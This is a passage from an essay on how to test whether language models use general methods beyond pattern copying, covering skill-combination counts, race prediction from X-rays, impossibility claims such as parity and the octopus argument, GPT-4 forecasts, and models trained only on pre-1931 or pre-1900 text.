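Each further skill multiplies this by 0.0144, giving about 0.001 for six skills. So at most about 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill ones can have appeared.

| Skills to combine | Combinations seen in training, at most | GPT-4's full marks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 12% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 8% |

A system that could only copy, even perfectly, would score no higher than the middle column. GPT-4 scored less than twice that limit with five skills and about 80 times the limit with six. Its six-skill score is therefore much stronger evidence that it can do more than copy, even though it is the lower of the two.

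The samples were small, however. The scores in the table cover only the combinations, out of 100 random ones, that contained no common skill. About 32 of the six-skill combinations should have qualified, so the 8% probably represents two or three texts. A perfect copier would average 0.03 texts in 32 attempts, so luck is still an unlikely explanation. The five-skill result probably represents about five texts. A copier could have produced nearly three, so luck could easily explain the difference.

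The estimate also assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. A textbook on rhetoric or logic might well use several of them on one page. The estimate uses RedPajama in place of GPT-4's own training data, which OpenAI has not published. If those data were ten times as large, a copier's limits would rise to about 70% for five skills and 1% for six, and only the six-skill result would still be evidence against copying. The grading is also open to doubt, because GPT-4 marked its own work, though the researchers spot-checked the marks and found that human graders disagreed with each other considerably.

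A more serious objection is that a new combination may need no new method. A program that picks a subject, a verb and an object at random from long lists will soon write a sentence that nobody has written before. The count rules out a system that copies whole texts, but a sceptic can suggest a better form of pattern prediction. The model might have a template for a metaphor, another for a red herring, and so on, and fill each one with words about sewing. Such a system might succeed far more often than one time in a thousand, and counting combinations cannot show how often.

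The sentence limit makes joining templates harder, because fitting six skills into five sentences means at least two must share a sentence. The graders also checked that the text made sense. Even if the model does join templates, its method would be general if it worked for almost any set of skills, just as column addition is general although it relies on memorised sums of single digits.

Yu and colleagues draw the narrower conclusion that GPT-4 goes beyond being a "stochastic parrot", critics' term for a language model that strings together familiar language by probability. They define going beyond this as correctly using combinations absent from the training text. The six-skill result is good evidence that GPT-4 can do this, but not that it can do so reliably, because it failed on more than nine in ten combinations.

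### Succeeding where people fail

People can add numbers and write about sewing, so an AI's success at these tasks is little evidence of whether it works by a human or non-human route. Success at a task that people can't do with the same input is stronger evidence of a non-human route. These made-up probabilities of success show why.

| | Stored answer or surface cue | General method like the human one | General method unlike the human one |
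|---|---|---|---|
| New problem that people can solve | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Judgement that people cannot make | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.8 |

Solving the new problem is strong evidence that the system has a general method, but it doesn't show whether the system works by a human route. Making the judgement is strong evidence against a human route, but it only doubles the odds that the system is using a general method rather than a surface cue. If people can't make a judgement themselves, they are also unlikely to know which cues might give the answer away, so they can't easily remove those cues. Hans the horse, for example, could read head movements that the people around him could not, including a committee of thirteen that had missed them.

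People may also fail a task because they lack time. Hardly anyone could add two 200-digit numbers in ten seconds, but a machine that did so might be using the same column method people use, only faster. The best examples are therefore tasks that people fail no matter how much time they have.

Medical images seem to provide some surprising successes. *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* describes networks that estimate a person's age, sex, smoking status and blood pressure from a photograph of the retina. The most thoroughly studied case is more troubling. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes networks trained to predict the race patients had reported to their hospital, using only an X-ray or another scan. Radiologists generally believe that nobody can do this.

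The researchers measured success with AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The chest X-ray results below are mostly for distinguishing Black patients from others.

| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the collection used in training | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from a different collection | 0.96–0.98 |
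| Chest X-rays with bone density information removed | 0.94–0.96 |
| Noisy chest X-rays | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build, without an image | 0.64–0.65 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |

Gichoya and colleagues also damaged the images in other ways. One filter removed the broad shapes and kept only fine detail. Models trained on the filtered images still did well when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. In another experiment, using only one ninth of each image worked almost as well in most cases as using the whole image. Results were better than chance even with images of four by four pixels.

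These controls are good evidence that the models did not rely on a local cue, such as a label in one corner, or simply estimate weight or disease. The filtered images are also strong evidence of a non-human route, because they show no anatomy for a person to use.

But a cue that affects the whole image, such as its overall brightness or contrast, could survive most of these controls, and later work found such cues. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that Burns, Zaiman and colleagues could predict race from the number of pixels in each shade of grey, without knowing where the pixels were (*Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, 2023). It also cites work by Lotter that traced much of the ability to predict race to how hospitals took the images, including whether the beam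 entered from the patient's front or back.

Gichoya and colleagues had argued against this possibility. They said that the models did not depend on local habits, because the models also worked on images from other hospitals, and that two of the hospital systems had imaged all patients in the same way, "presumably independently of race". The later findings cast doubt on that presumption. When patients are too ill to stand, hospitals often X-ray them from the front. If this is more common for one group across many American hospitals, a model that has learned the difference will also succeed on images from a hospital that was not in its training data.

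Other attempts to find the cause have had mixed results. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) generated altered X-rays to see what changed a model's prediction. More conspicuous bones made the model more likely to predict that a patient was Black, which might reflect real differences in bone density. An expert panel thought two other features were probably side effects of who gets which diagnosis or type of X-ray. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that most of the information about race in heart scans lay outside the heart, such as in the fat under the skin and in image faults.

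*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the ability largely to causes other than biology. The study used an AI system to describe how X-rays that a classifier confidently labelled White differed from those it labelled Asian, and many of the differences concerned tubes and implanted devices. The classifier's accuracy of only about 75% weakens this evidence, because it may not have used the same information as the 2022 models. The AI system also describes differences in the language of radiology, so it could easily miss a pattern that radiologists have no words for.

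The cause matters because it changes what the capability is. If the models use differences in the body, they should still work when a hospital takes every image in the same way. If they use the direction of the beam, they can reliably predict recorded race under current hospital practice but would fail if that practice changed. The cause is especially hard to settle for race because Gichoya and colleagues define it as a social, political and legal category, so a model can predict it only through things that correlate with it. Blood pressure, by contrast, is a physical quantity that could plausibly affect the vessels in a retina.

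We also can't be sure that people are unable to identify race from an X-ray. The models learned from many thousands of labelled images, while radiologists, as Shen and colleagues note, have no training in the task. A radiologist can often see which way the beam went, but has had no reason to connect this with race. A fair comparison would give people a few thousand labelled images and correct their guesses. If they learned to do it, the route would be one that people can use too, though it would still differ from how they normally read an X-ray.

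An experiment with ordinary photographs provides clearer evidence of useful patterns that people can't see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues changed the pixels of a photograph of, say, a dog by amounts too small for people to notice, until a trained network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did this across a whole training set, so to a person the photographs looked mislabelled. A new network trained only on this set still classified unaltered photographs far better than chance.

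A person who studied the same set would have learned that cats look like dogs. The network learned to recognize real cats by a non-human route. It could only have learned this from the pattern in the tiny changes, so that pattern must also occur in photographs of real cats. Stored answers can't explain the result, since the test photographs were new and the training labels looked wrong.

The same route is easy to sabotage, because anyone who can make such tiny changes to an image can make the network label a dog as a cat without a person noticing. It is reliable for sorting holiday photographs but not for filtering images that people have a reason to disguise.

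## Saying in advance what a system should never be able to do

An impossibility claim is a prediction that a given kind of system will never do a given task. A sceptic who makes one is saying that pattern prediction can't do the task. If a system of that kind later does it, the sceptic can't easily reply that pattern prediction would have managed it anyway. Few published claims are precise enough to make that reply difficult.

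### What the claim has to contain

In August 2022, a user of the online forum LessWrong asked for the least impressive thing that GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, would be unable to do. One of the answers in the thread, *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do*, was the parity problem: telling whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Its author ruled out written steps but said little else. A testable version would need five parts:

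- the kind of system: a language model with a fixed number of layers, trained only to predict text;
- its tools and data: no calculator, no programs, no written steps, and none of the test strings in its training text;
- the task: random strings of 1,000 digits;
- the pass mark: 95 correct out of 100, which a model that guessed would practically never reach;
- the reason: the model has too few layers to go through the digits one at a time.

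If the claim doesn't mention tools, a model can pass by running a one-line program. If the claim has no pass mark, the two sides can argue about whether 70 out of 100 counts.

People most often leave out the reason they expect a system to fail, but that reason connects the task to a theory. Someone who expects GPT-4 to fail at parity only because GPT-3 failed has made a forecast about one model. If GPT-4 succeeds, that person was wrong about GPT-4 but can still believe that language models only predict patterns.

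A forecast about the next model can be checked soon after its release, but the claim that no language model will ever succeed can never be proved right, because a better model may always follow. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes approvingly, Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, recommends keeping an "impossibility list" and trying its tasks again on each new model. Despite its name, the list is of tasks that AI can't do yet but almost can. Someone who believes in a permanent limit could add a dated forecast, such as that no model will pass by 2030. If the forecast came true, it would support the permanent limit only a little, since slow progress would explain it just as well.

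### One success against many failures

A single pass on the full test, under the stated conditions, refutes an impossibility claim. One correct string is not a pass if the pass mark is 95 out of 100. No number of failures can prove the claim, because the way people asked may have caused them.

One forecaster in the 2022 thread said that GPT-4 would not be able to multiply five-digit numbers, that the middle digits would be wrong, and that writing out the steps would not help. After the release, someone asked GPT-4 to multiply 12345 × 13579 step by step. It answered 167,461,605, but the correct answer is 167,632,755. The first three digits and the last were right, and the five in between were wrong, as the forecaster had predicted.

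Another user then got the correct answer with three prompts. The user first told GPT-4 to multiply each digit of one number by the whole of the other, then to check those products and add the right number of zeros to each, and finally to add the results one at a time, with a sentence for each addition. The user supplied this method, which children learn at school, and GPT-4 only had to carry it out. One correct product isn't enough to show that GPT-4 could do this reliably, but the earlier failure didn't show that the task was beyond it.

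A commenter in another thread, *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?*, asked how anyone can know that they have given a model "the right prompt". Nobody can, because there are too many prompts to try. If a model fails all 60 attempts with one prompt, its chance of success with that prompt is probably below 5%, since a model with a 5% chance would fail all 60 less than one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Its chance with a different prompt could still be higher.

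A low success rate can also be an early sign of an ability. One user told GPT-3 to assume that "mouse" means "world" and asked which is bigger, a mouse or a rat. It answered "mouse" only 2 times out of 15, but without the instruction it answered "rat" all 15 times, so the instruction probably had some effect. A later model got the question right.

### Formal limits

The best ground for an impossibility claim is a mathematical proof. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks in which each layer lets every token draw on information from other tokens. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reviews what has been proved about them, mostly by comparing them with circuits of logic gates. A transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is, so a circuit of fixed depth can imitate it. The circuit may have more gates side by side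 for a longer input, but the longest chain of gates from input to output does not grow.

The gates this circuit needs depend on how precisely the transformer calculates. If it stores each number with a fixed number of digits, AND, OR and NOT gates are enough. If the precision can grow slowly as inputs get longer, the circuit also needs majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

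The parity problem, deciding whether a string of binary digits has an odd number of 1s, shows how much the choice of gates matters. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that a fixed-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can't solve it for strings of every length unless the number of gates grows unmanageably. It becomes easy if the circuit can also use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1. Adding some constant inputs to a majority gate makes it test whether at least k digits are 1, for any chosen k. A string has exactly k ones if it passes the test for k and fails the test for k + 1. The circuit can run all these tests at once, and a final OR gate then outputs 1 if the number of ones is odd.

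The reason given for the parity claim is therefore not good enough. A model with too few layers to go through the digits one at a time might still count them all together. If a model with 100 layers passed the test on strings of 1,000 digits, it would have to combine many digits at once in each layer, while most people would work along the string. The formal analysis would then be good evidence of a non-human route, even though it hadn't ruled out the capability.

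Real models calculate with fixed precision, so in principle they must fail to compute parity in a single pass at some input length. The proofs don't give that length, so they can't show that a particular model will fail on 1,000 digits. They are about inputs that can grow without limit, whereas Kolaitis and Sengupta note that a real model accepts only a limited number of tokens, such as 256,000.

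For some other tasks, the limit depends on a conjecture. *Let Me Think!* (2025) considers the problem of telling whether two points in a network are connected, such as whether a traveller can get from one airport to another by a series of flights. Most experts believe that fixed-depth circuits can't solve this, even with majority gates, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that it is still possible that such circuits can do everything an ordinary computer can do in polynomial time, the usual mathematical standard for a manageable amount of work.

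Making the model wider, by using more numbers to represent each token, probably wouldn't help. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), the width would have to grow so fast with the length of the input that it would soon be impractical. Adding a few layers as inputs get longer would probably help, because if each layer could double the number of flights the model had followed, ten layers would be enough for a journey of 1,024 flights and twenty for over a million.

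Writing out intermediate steps helps even more. To solve the parity problem for 1011, a model can write "odd, odd, even, odd", one word for each digit. Each word depends only on the word before it and the next digit, so each pass needs only a small computation. How far this extends a transformer's abilities depends on how many steps it may write.

| Steps allowed for an input of length n | What an idealised transformer can do |
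|---|---|
| None, or about log n | No more than a fixed-depth circuit with majority gates |
| About n | At least everything a computer can do in about n steps |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly what a computer can do in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that a Turing machine can do |

In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, which moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The transformer has nowhere to store the tape, so it writes down each move instead. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, it adds up all the past moves to calculate that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what the machine wrote.

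These results describe what a transformer could do with the right parameters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by Merrill and Sabharwal, warns that such results don't show that training will find those parameters. Proofs of what a transformer can't do don't have this limitation, because they hold however developers train it.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that steps matter. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 result in which a model with six billion parameters solved 20.6% of a set of school maths problems when it wrote out its working and 5.2% after training to answer directly. The model was weak by current standards, but the result is what the theory would predict.

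Formal limits therefore firmly support a narrow claim about models that answer in one pass. Most people now use models that write out steps, often thousands of them, and the proofs rule out very little of what people ask these models to do.

### The octopus

Other impossibility claims are based on a system's training data. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. By form they mean the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use e to communicate. Understanding is getting from e to i. Because text contains only e, they hold that training on more of it makes no difference.

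"Climbing towards NLU: On Meaning, Form, and Understanding in the Age of Data" illustrates its argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English at first, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns and can listen for as long as it likes. It never sees the islands or anything on them. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

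Bender and Koller expect O to handle small talk convincingly. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, O can only say something like "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to reply that way to similar messages. They accept that A might be satisfied with this. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller are sure that O will fail, because it can't connect the words to the things they refer to.

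The story doesn't work well as a test because Bender and Koller don't say what a good answer about the bear would be. They also say that answering takes reasoning and creative thinking as well as a grasp of meaning, so O might fail for lack of reasoning or creativity. A person who knew the world only from a few years of other people's telegrams might not do much better.

Bender and Koller give a reason why O couldn't bluff for ever. People always have new things to say, so O "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This overlooks the possibility that O could use a general method, as people do when they add numbers they have never added before. If a system trained only on text kept giving good advice about new emergencies, memorisation could not explain it. Bender and Koller would then have to accept either that the system had learned meaning from form or that giving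 good advice doesn't require meaning.

In an appendix, they gave GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the words "Three plus five equals" and let it continue. In five attempts it gave seven, six, ten, five and, once, no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". This claim was unusually clear because they had defined a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained only to predict text, disproved it the same year by doing simple arithmetic. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay, uses the claim as an example of how far models had exceeded expectations.

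The task was also a poor test of their theory. The words "three plus five equals eight" surely appear in a large body of text, and the theory allows a model to repeat them, so a stored answer would refute the claim. GPT-J, one of the models that seem to add with a helix, is better evidence against the theory because it too learned only from predicting text. It is hard to see how a system could add that way without any connection between number words and quantities, though Bender and Koller might reply that quantities inside a model are still not things in the world.

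Two other thought experiments in the paper have more exact conditions. In one, a language model is trained on all the working Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any examples of programs' inputs and outputs, and must then predict what a new program will output. In the other, a model is trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing linking the two, and must then answer questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call these tests "ridiculous" and "patently unfair", and say that this is the point, because the training data lack what the model would need.

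Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that specify what another program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a system might learn from these if its developers had equipped it to interpret them, but said it would then have learned from more than form. They made the same exception for collections of questions with marked answers.

Bender and Koller's theory is about systems trained on form alone, so most of the evidence doesn't apply to it. Developers train current chatbots on instructions, people's ratings, images and the results of running code, so a chatbot's success or failure with the bear or the Java program is not evidence for or against the theory. Ordinary web pages also contain many worked sums, questions with answers, and programs printed next to their output. If all of these count as more than form, hardly anyone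 has ever trained a model on form alone. Someone could still run the Java test by removing the unit tests, comments and recorded outputs from a large body of code and training a model on the rest.

Some translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated sentences to show which expressions correspond. Bender and Koller also write that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they then suggest that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. For the result to test their conclusion, they would have needed to choose between these readings beforehand.

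### Observed failures

Past failures by similar systems are the weakest ground for saying that a system will never do something. In a podcast interview in January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said everyone knows that if you push a table, an object on it will move too. He believed that no text explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, however powerful it became. Chatbots were soon correctly answering that the object would move.

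LeCun gave a reason, but it rested on an impression of what people write down. Text has plenty of cups on trays and luggage on carts, and a model that can generalise from these doesn't need a sentence about tables. His example also spread online, so a fair test would now need different objects.

The software engineer Victor Taelin tested a similar belief with his own money. In 2024 he wrote that "GPTs will NEVER solve the A::B problem", a puzzle about rewriting symbols, and offered $10,000 for a solution. He thought their failure showed that such models process information too rigidly to learn truly new problems or reason at length. Someone claimed the prize within a day, according to *What can LLMs never do?*, an essay from the same year. A model's failures may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt. A prize is a sensible way to test a "never" because it gives many people a reason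 to look for one.

The essay draws conclusions from failures at Wordle, a word-guessing game, and at patterns of cells that change by fixed rules. Its author trained a GPT model on rows of 32 cells and found that it failed on rows of 64 or 96. This is good evidence that this model had not learned the general rule, but weak evidence about language models as a class. The essay also reports that another user got Claude Opus to work through such patterns one generation at a time.

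*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* took failures at rearranging coloured blocks, planning trips and solving ARC puzzles as possible signs that language models can't reason in a fully general way. Its author later wrote in an added note that o1-preview did much better with the blocks, even when the wording disguised the problem, and that readers should become more confident that language models can reason generally. Some of the failures weren't the models' fault. A reader found that one scheduling question left out the travel time between two San Francisco districts, which was needed to solve it.

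It is also hard to guess which failures will last. The blog post *gpt-4 prediction* points out that GPT models had to be larger to learn fairly simple arithmetic than to translate well between many languages, though most people would find translation harder. Its author was tempted to answer the 2022 question with Morse code, which seemed as safe a guess as any, but the only basis for it was that no earlier GPT model could read Morse code.

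### A question to a panel in 2017

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, describes an early attempt to collect predictions in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). At a conference, a panel of well-known AI researchers had mostly agreed that machines with human-level general intelligence were very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years.

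After a silence, two of them answered, more tentatively than they had spoken before. One said a robot would not be able to put away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and the other named a score on Winograd schemas, a language test.

Yudkowsky concluded that the researchers had not based their confidence about the distant future on any model of progress, since such a model should also yield predictions about the next two years. This doesn't quite follow, because someone can be sure that a glacier won't reach the sea this century without knowing how far it will move by next summer. The researchers also had a social reason for caution, which Yudkowsky mentions. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room, and anyone who named something too easy might soon see his company do it. Still, their silence suggests that they had no predictions ready, and so had probably not asked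 themselves what their view ruled out.

The question was also about the pace of the whole field. The panellist who named the language test added that the forecast applied whatever techniques people used. If the forecast had failed, it would have shown that progress was faster than expected, but not that any particular kind of system could do more than predict patterns.

### What people said GPT-4 could not do

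The 2022 LessWrong thread came closer to testing a kind of system, because people were asked to state their assumptions about one model. Many also said how confident they were. Some of the results below come from Bing's chatbot, which used a version of GPT-4.

| What GPT-4 would be unable to do | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest worthwhile improvements to AI systems | 95% | Too vague to score |
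| Learn a new board game as complex as chess from written rules, and play it as well as an average beginner | 90% | Nobody in the thread ran the test |
| Give today's date | 90%, then 80% | Forecast wrong |
| Recognise a picture made of typed characters | 85% | About 20% correct in a rough trial, but no pass mark, so not scored |
| Write limericks that reliably rhyme and scan | 80% | Forecast right, as its author judged it |
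| Explain a less obvious effect of letting chess pawns advance six squares | 70% | Forecast probably wrong |
| Reverse short strings of text | 65% | Forecast wrong |
| Count how often a word appears in a sentence, for counts above nine | Over 60% | Users tested only a count of five, so not scored |

If the four forecasts with a result had been well calibrated, about three should have come true, but only one did. But four is a small sample, and people may have been more eager to report a surprising success than an expected failure.

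The forecast about reversing strings was the most informative. Shortly before the release, its author clarified that the strings should be about 80 to 100 characters long and that the model could not use a program. GPT-4 then correctly reversed a 76-character sentence, and after further successes the author accepted that the forecast was wrong. Bing's chatbot made two small mistakes when reversing the same sentence, including "wuorht" for "werht". The user who tried it took the mistakes as a sign that the model had itself learned to reverse text, since a program would have made none.

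The forecast about chess pawns left some room for judgement. It required an effect that was "not immediately obvious", with a plausible justification. Bing's chatbot explained that pawns could now reach the far side and promote much more easily, so a pawn with no enemy pawns in its way would be very valuable. That is close to one of the forecast's examples of a good answer, but another judge might have found it obvious.

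The forecast about the date failed because OpenAI gave the model the date along with its instructions. The forecast had not specified what information the model would have. When another user pointed out that Google's LaMDA could already search the web, people in the thread disagreed about whether such help should count. Some thought looking something up was uninteresting because ordinary software could already do it. Others replied that a model that learns when to use a tool has learned something useful, and that people look at clocks too. Both sides have a point, since a model with a search tool can tell people the date, but its success is very weak evidence of how the model itself works.

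This matters more for current models. The strongest models of late 2026 can reverse a string or count words by writing and running a short program, so neither task is a useful test of them unless the tester rules out tools. Testing a current model on the other tasks would require what the forecasts lacked, such as a group of beginners to play the board game, or a fixed set of pictures and a pass mark.

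The most confident forecast in the table was also the hardest to score. Its author gave 95% to each of several statements, including that GPT-4's suggestions for improving its own code would be "very weak at best" and that an AI researcher would judge its ideas for getting more data or computing power to be hopeless. The author didn't say which researcher would decide, or how weak the suggestions had to be. After a commenter objected that one good idea among thousands would refute a statement about every idea, the author explained that the statement was about ten ideas at a time, and that up to one idea in 200 might be good. At that rate, all ten would be bad 95% of the time (0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.95). The forecast was therefore that GPT-4 would rarely help, although it had read as a claim that GPT-4 could never help. Ten bad ideas in a row could not show which was true.

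One prediction without a stated confidence was better designed than most of those in the table. Its author predicted that GPT-4 could not play Twenty Questions without cheating unless it had some external memory. A person playing this game picks an object at the start and remembers it while the other player tries to identify it by asking questions. The author thought GPT-4 could keep its choice only in the conversation, where the other player would see it, and so would make up an object at the end to fit the answers it had already given.

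This reasoning may not hold, because a transformer can use its internal results for earlier tokens and might store a choice there without writing it down. A model with hidden written reasoning could also note the object where the other player can't see it. But the prediction is easy to test. Someone can stop the game after ten questions, ask what the object is, then return to the same point and ask again many times. A model that had chosen an object should name the same one every time. If it named a piano, then a wardrobe, then a canoe, and each fitted all ten answers, it would be keeping its answers consistent by a route that hardly any person would use.

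## Testing models whose training data stop before the discovery

Several tasks that people expected models to fail were poor tests, because the answer was already in the training text or soon would be. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a past discovery, training a model only on text written before it, and asking the model to make the discovery itself. The model can't have memorized an answer that nobody had written down, and the researchers can still check its work because they know the answer.

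Telling a current model to pretend that the year is 1911 would be much cheaper, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that this doesn't reliably remove its knowledge of later years. The instruction is especially unreliable when that knowledge is connected to the question only through cause and effect. For example, a model might advise an investor in 1911 to buy shares in explosives without ever mentioning the coming war.

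Testers can also disguise the discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn known scientific results into puzzles without the field's terms, then ask models to solve them. A model can't find the answer by recognising a name, but the solution is still in its training data. A clean test needs a new model trained only on text written before the discovery.

### The Einstein test

In February 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis which ability would convince him that a system had artificial general intelligence, which he defines as having all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. According to *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026), a transcript from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc), he suggested training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis thought that current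 systems would fail and that success was still a few years away. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports the same proposal under the name "Einstein Test".

Hassabis described the idea in a few sentences and did not say what would count as a pass. In May 2026, five researchers published a fuller protocol, also called the Einstein Test.

1. The developers hand over their system's design and training procedure.
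2. A committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough without telling the developers which one. It collects what people knew before the breakthrough, and the system may learn from nothing else.
3. The testers describe the problems that scientists of the time had not solved. They try not to draw attention to facts whose importance became clear only later.
4. Another team acts as the system's research assistants. If the system asks for the result of an experiment that was possible at the time, they supply it. If the experiment was not possible, the system may design another approach, and the team has to carry it out.
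5. The test ends when the system announces a solution or gives up. Experts check the answer formally, and the system passes if its theory is equivalent to the historical one or better.

Keeping the choice of discovery secret prevents developers from building a system around it. The fourth stage also shows what the system predicts. For example, a system that requested a measurement of how far starlight bends near the Sun would probably have a theory in which the bending matters.

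Two of the rules need more work. One is that the test also ends if the system asserts that a wrong answer is right. Einstein would have failed under that rule. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) describes how Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations in 1913, rejected them by mistake and published others. Einstein took about two years to abandon the published equations.

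A formal comparison could also pass a system that had discovered very little. If the target were special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory, the training text would include Hendrik Lorentz's work. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* explains that Lorentz kept the ether, the medium supposed to carry light, and proposed that objects moving through it become shorter. By 1904 he had most of the equations that Einstein would use. A system that repeated them would match much of special relativity while still assuming that the ether exists. The judges would therefore need to examine how the system interpreted its equations.

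The protocol also doesn't specify how long a system may take or how many discoveries it must make. The number of discoveries matters because a capability has to be reliable, and one rediscovery might be luck.

### A model that stops at 1930

Nobody has run the full protocol, but researchers have begun to build the models it would need. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. It was the largest such model its developers knew of.

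Levine and colleagues tested whether a model trained on such text could write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. They put a few Python functions in the prompt as examples, then gave problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks. A model got credit for a problem if at least one of its 100 attempts was right.

In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message with a five-place shift cipher, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign, which decodes every letter correctly. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, which undo other functions.

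The scoring makes that hard to judge. A model that mostly copies the function in front of it, and happens to change that one sign in one attempt out of 50, would still have an 87% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Counting how many of talkie's attempts made this change, and how many made some other small change, would be more informative. Testers could also use a function that doubles a number and adds 5. To undo it, a program has to subtract 5 and then halve the result, so changing one sign isn't enough.

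All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. They are good evidence that a model can use a notation it never saw in training, but weak evidence that it can program. Levine and colleagues say that this ability is not yet notable, though it improves slowly and steadily as the models get larger.

To help interpret talkie's failures, the researchers trained a "modern twin", a model with the same structure and amount of training computation, on text from the modern web. Models trained on the web did far better at Python, as expected, since the web is full of code. talkie also did worse than its twin on general tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed about half of that gap. The two models were similar at basic language understanding and working with numbers. Without the twin, someone could easily have mistaken talkie's ignorance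 of the modern world for an inability to reason.

### A model that stops before 1900

张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper, describes an experiment by Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher. Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and hoped it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. His prompts described observations that physicists could make at the time. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Einstein explained this in 1905 by supposing that light delivers its energy in separate packets.

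The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea. But it usually failed, and 张 reports that it mostly imitated the language of old physics without understanding how the phenomena were related.

The answer about pulses is weak evidence of a discovery. Isaac Newton had described light as a stream of particles, and in the 1890s George Stokes explained X-rays as irregular pulses in the ether, so a model could have assembled the phrase from its training data. Someone who already knows the answer can also easily pick out the promising sentence from many poor ones. A fairer method would be to mix the model's answers with others from the physics of the same period and ask judges to rank them without knowing which came from the model.

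Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about an elevator. A physicist in a closed elevator that accelerates through empty space would see dropped objects fall to the floor, just as they do on Earth. This led Einstein to the equivalence principle, the idea that acceleration and gravity have the same effects locally. A prompt that describes the elevator therefore already supplies much of the insight the model is supposed to reach. The model still failed to produce general relativity, but it was small. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), which calls the model GPT-1900, gives its size as 3.29 billion parameters. Before instruction training, it got 37% on an easy multiple-choice science test for schoolchildren, where guessing would give about 25%.

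### How later knowledge gets in

Text dated before the cutoff may have been written later, because editors add introductions and footnotes to old books and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Modern text-recognition software can also insert later facts as it transcribes a page, so Levine and colleagues used older software, even though it makes more mistakes. They also filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but their model, talkie, could still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

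Luo and colleagues measured these leaks while building TypewriterLM, a model whose training text ends in 1913. They asked several models about 1,744 historical events. A current model then judged whether each answer contained correct information that was not already in the question, though the answer did not have to give the right year.

| Model after instruction training | Training text ends | Events known from before that date | Events known from after it |
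|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

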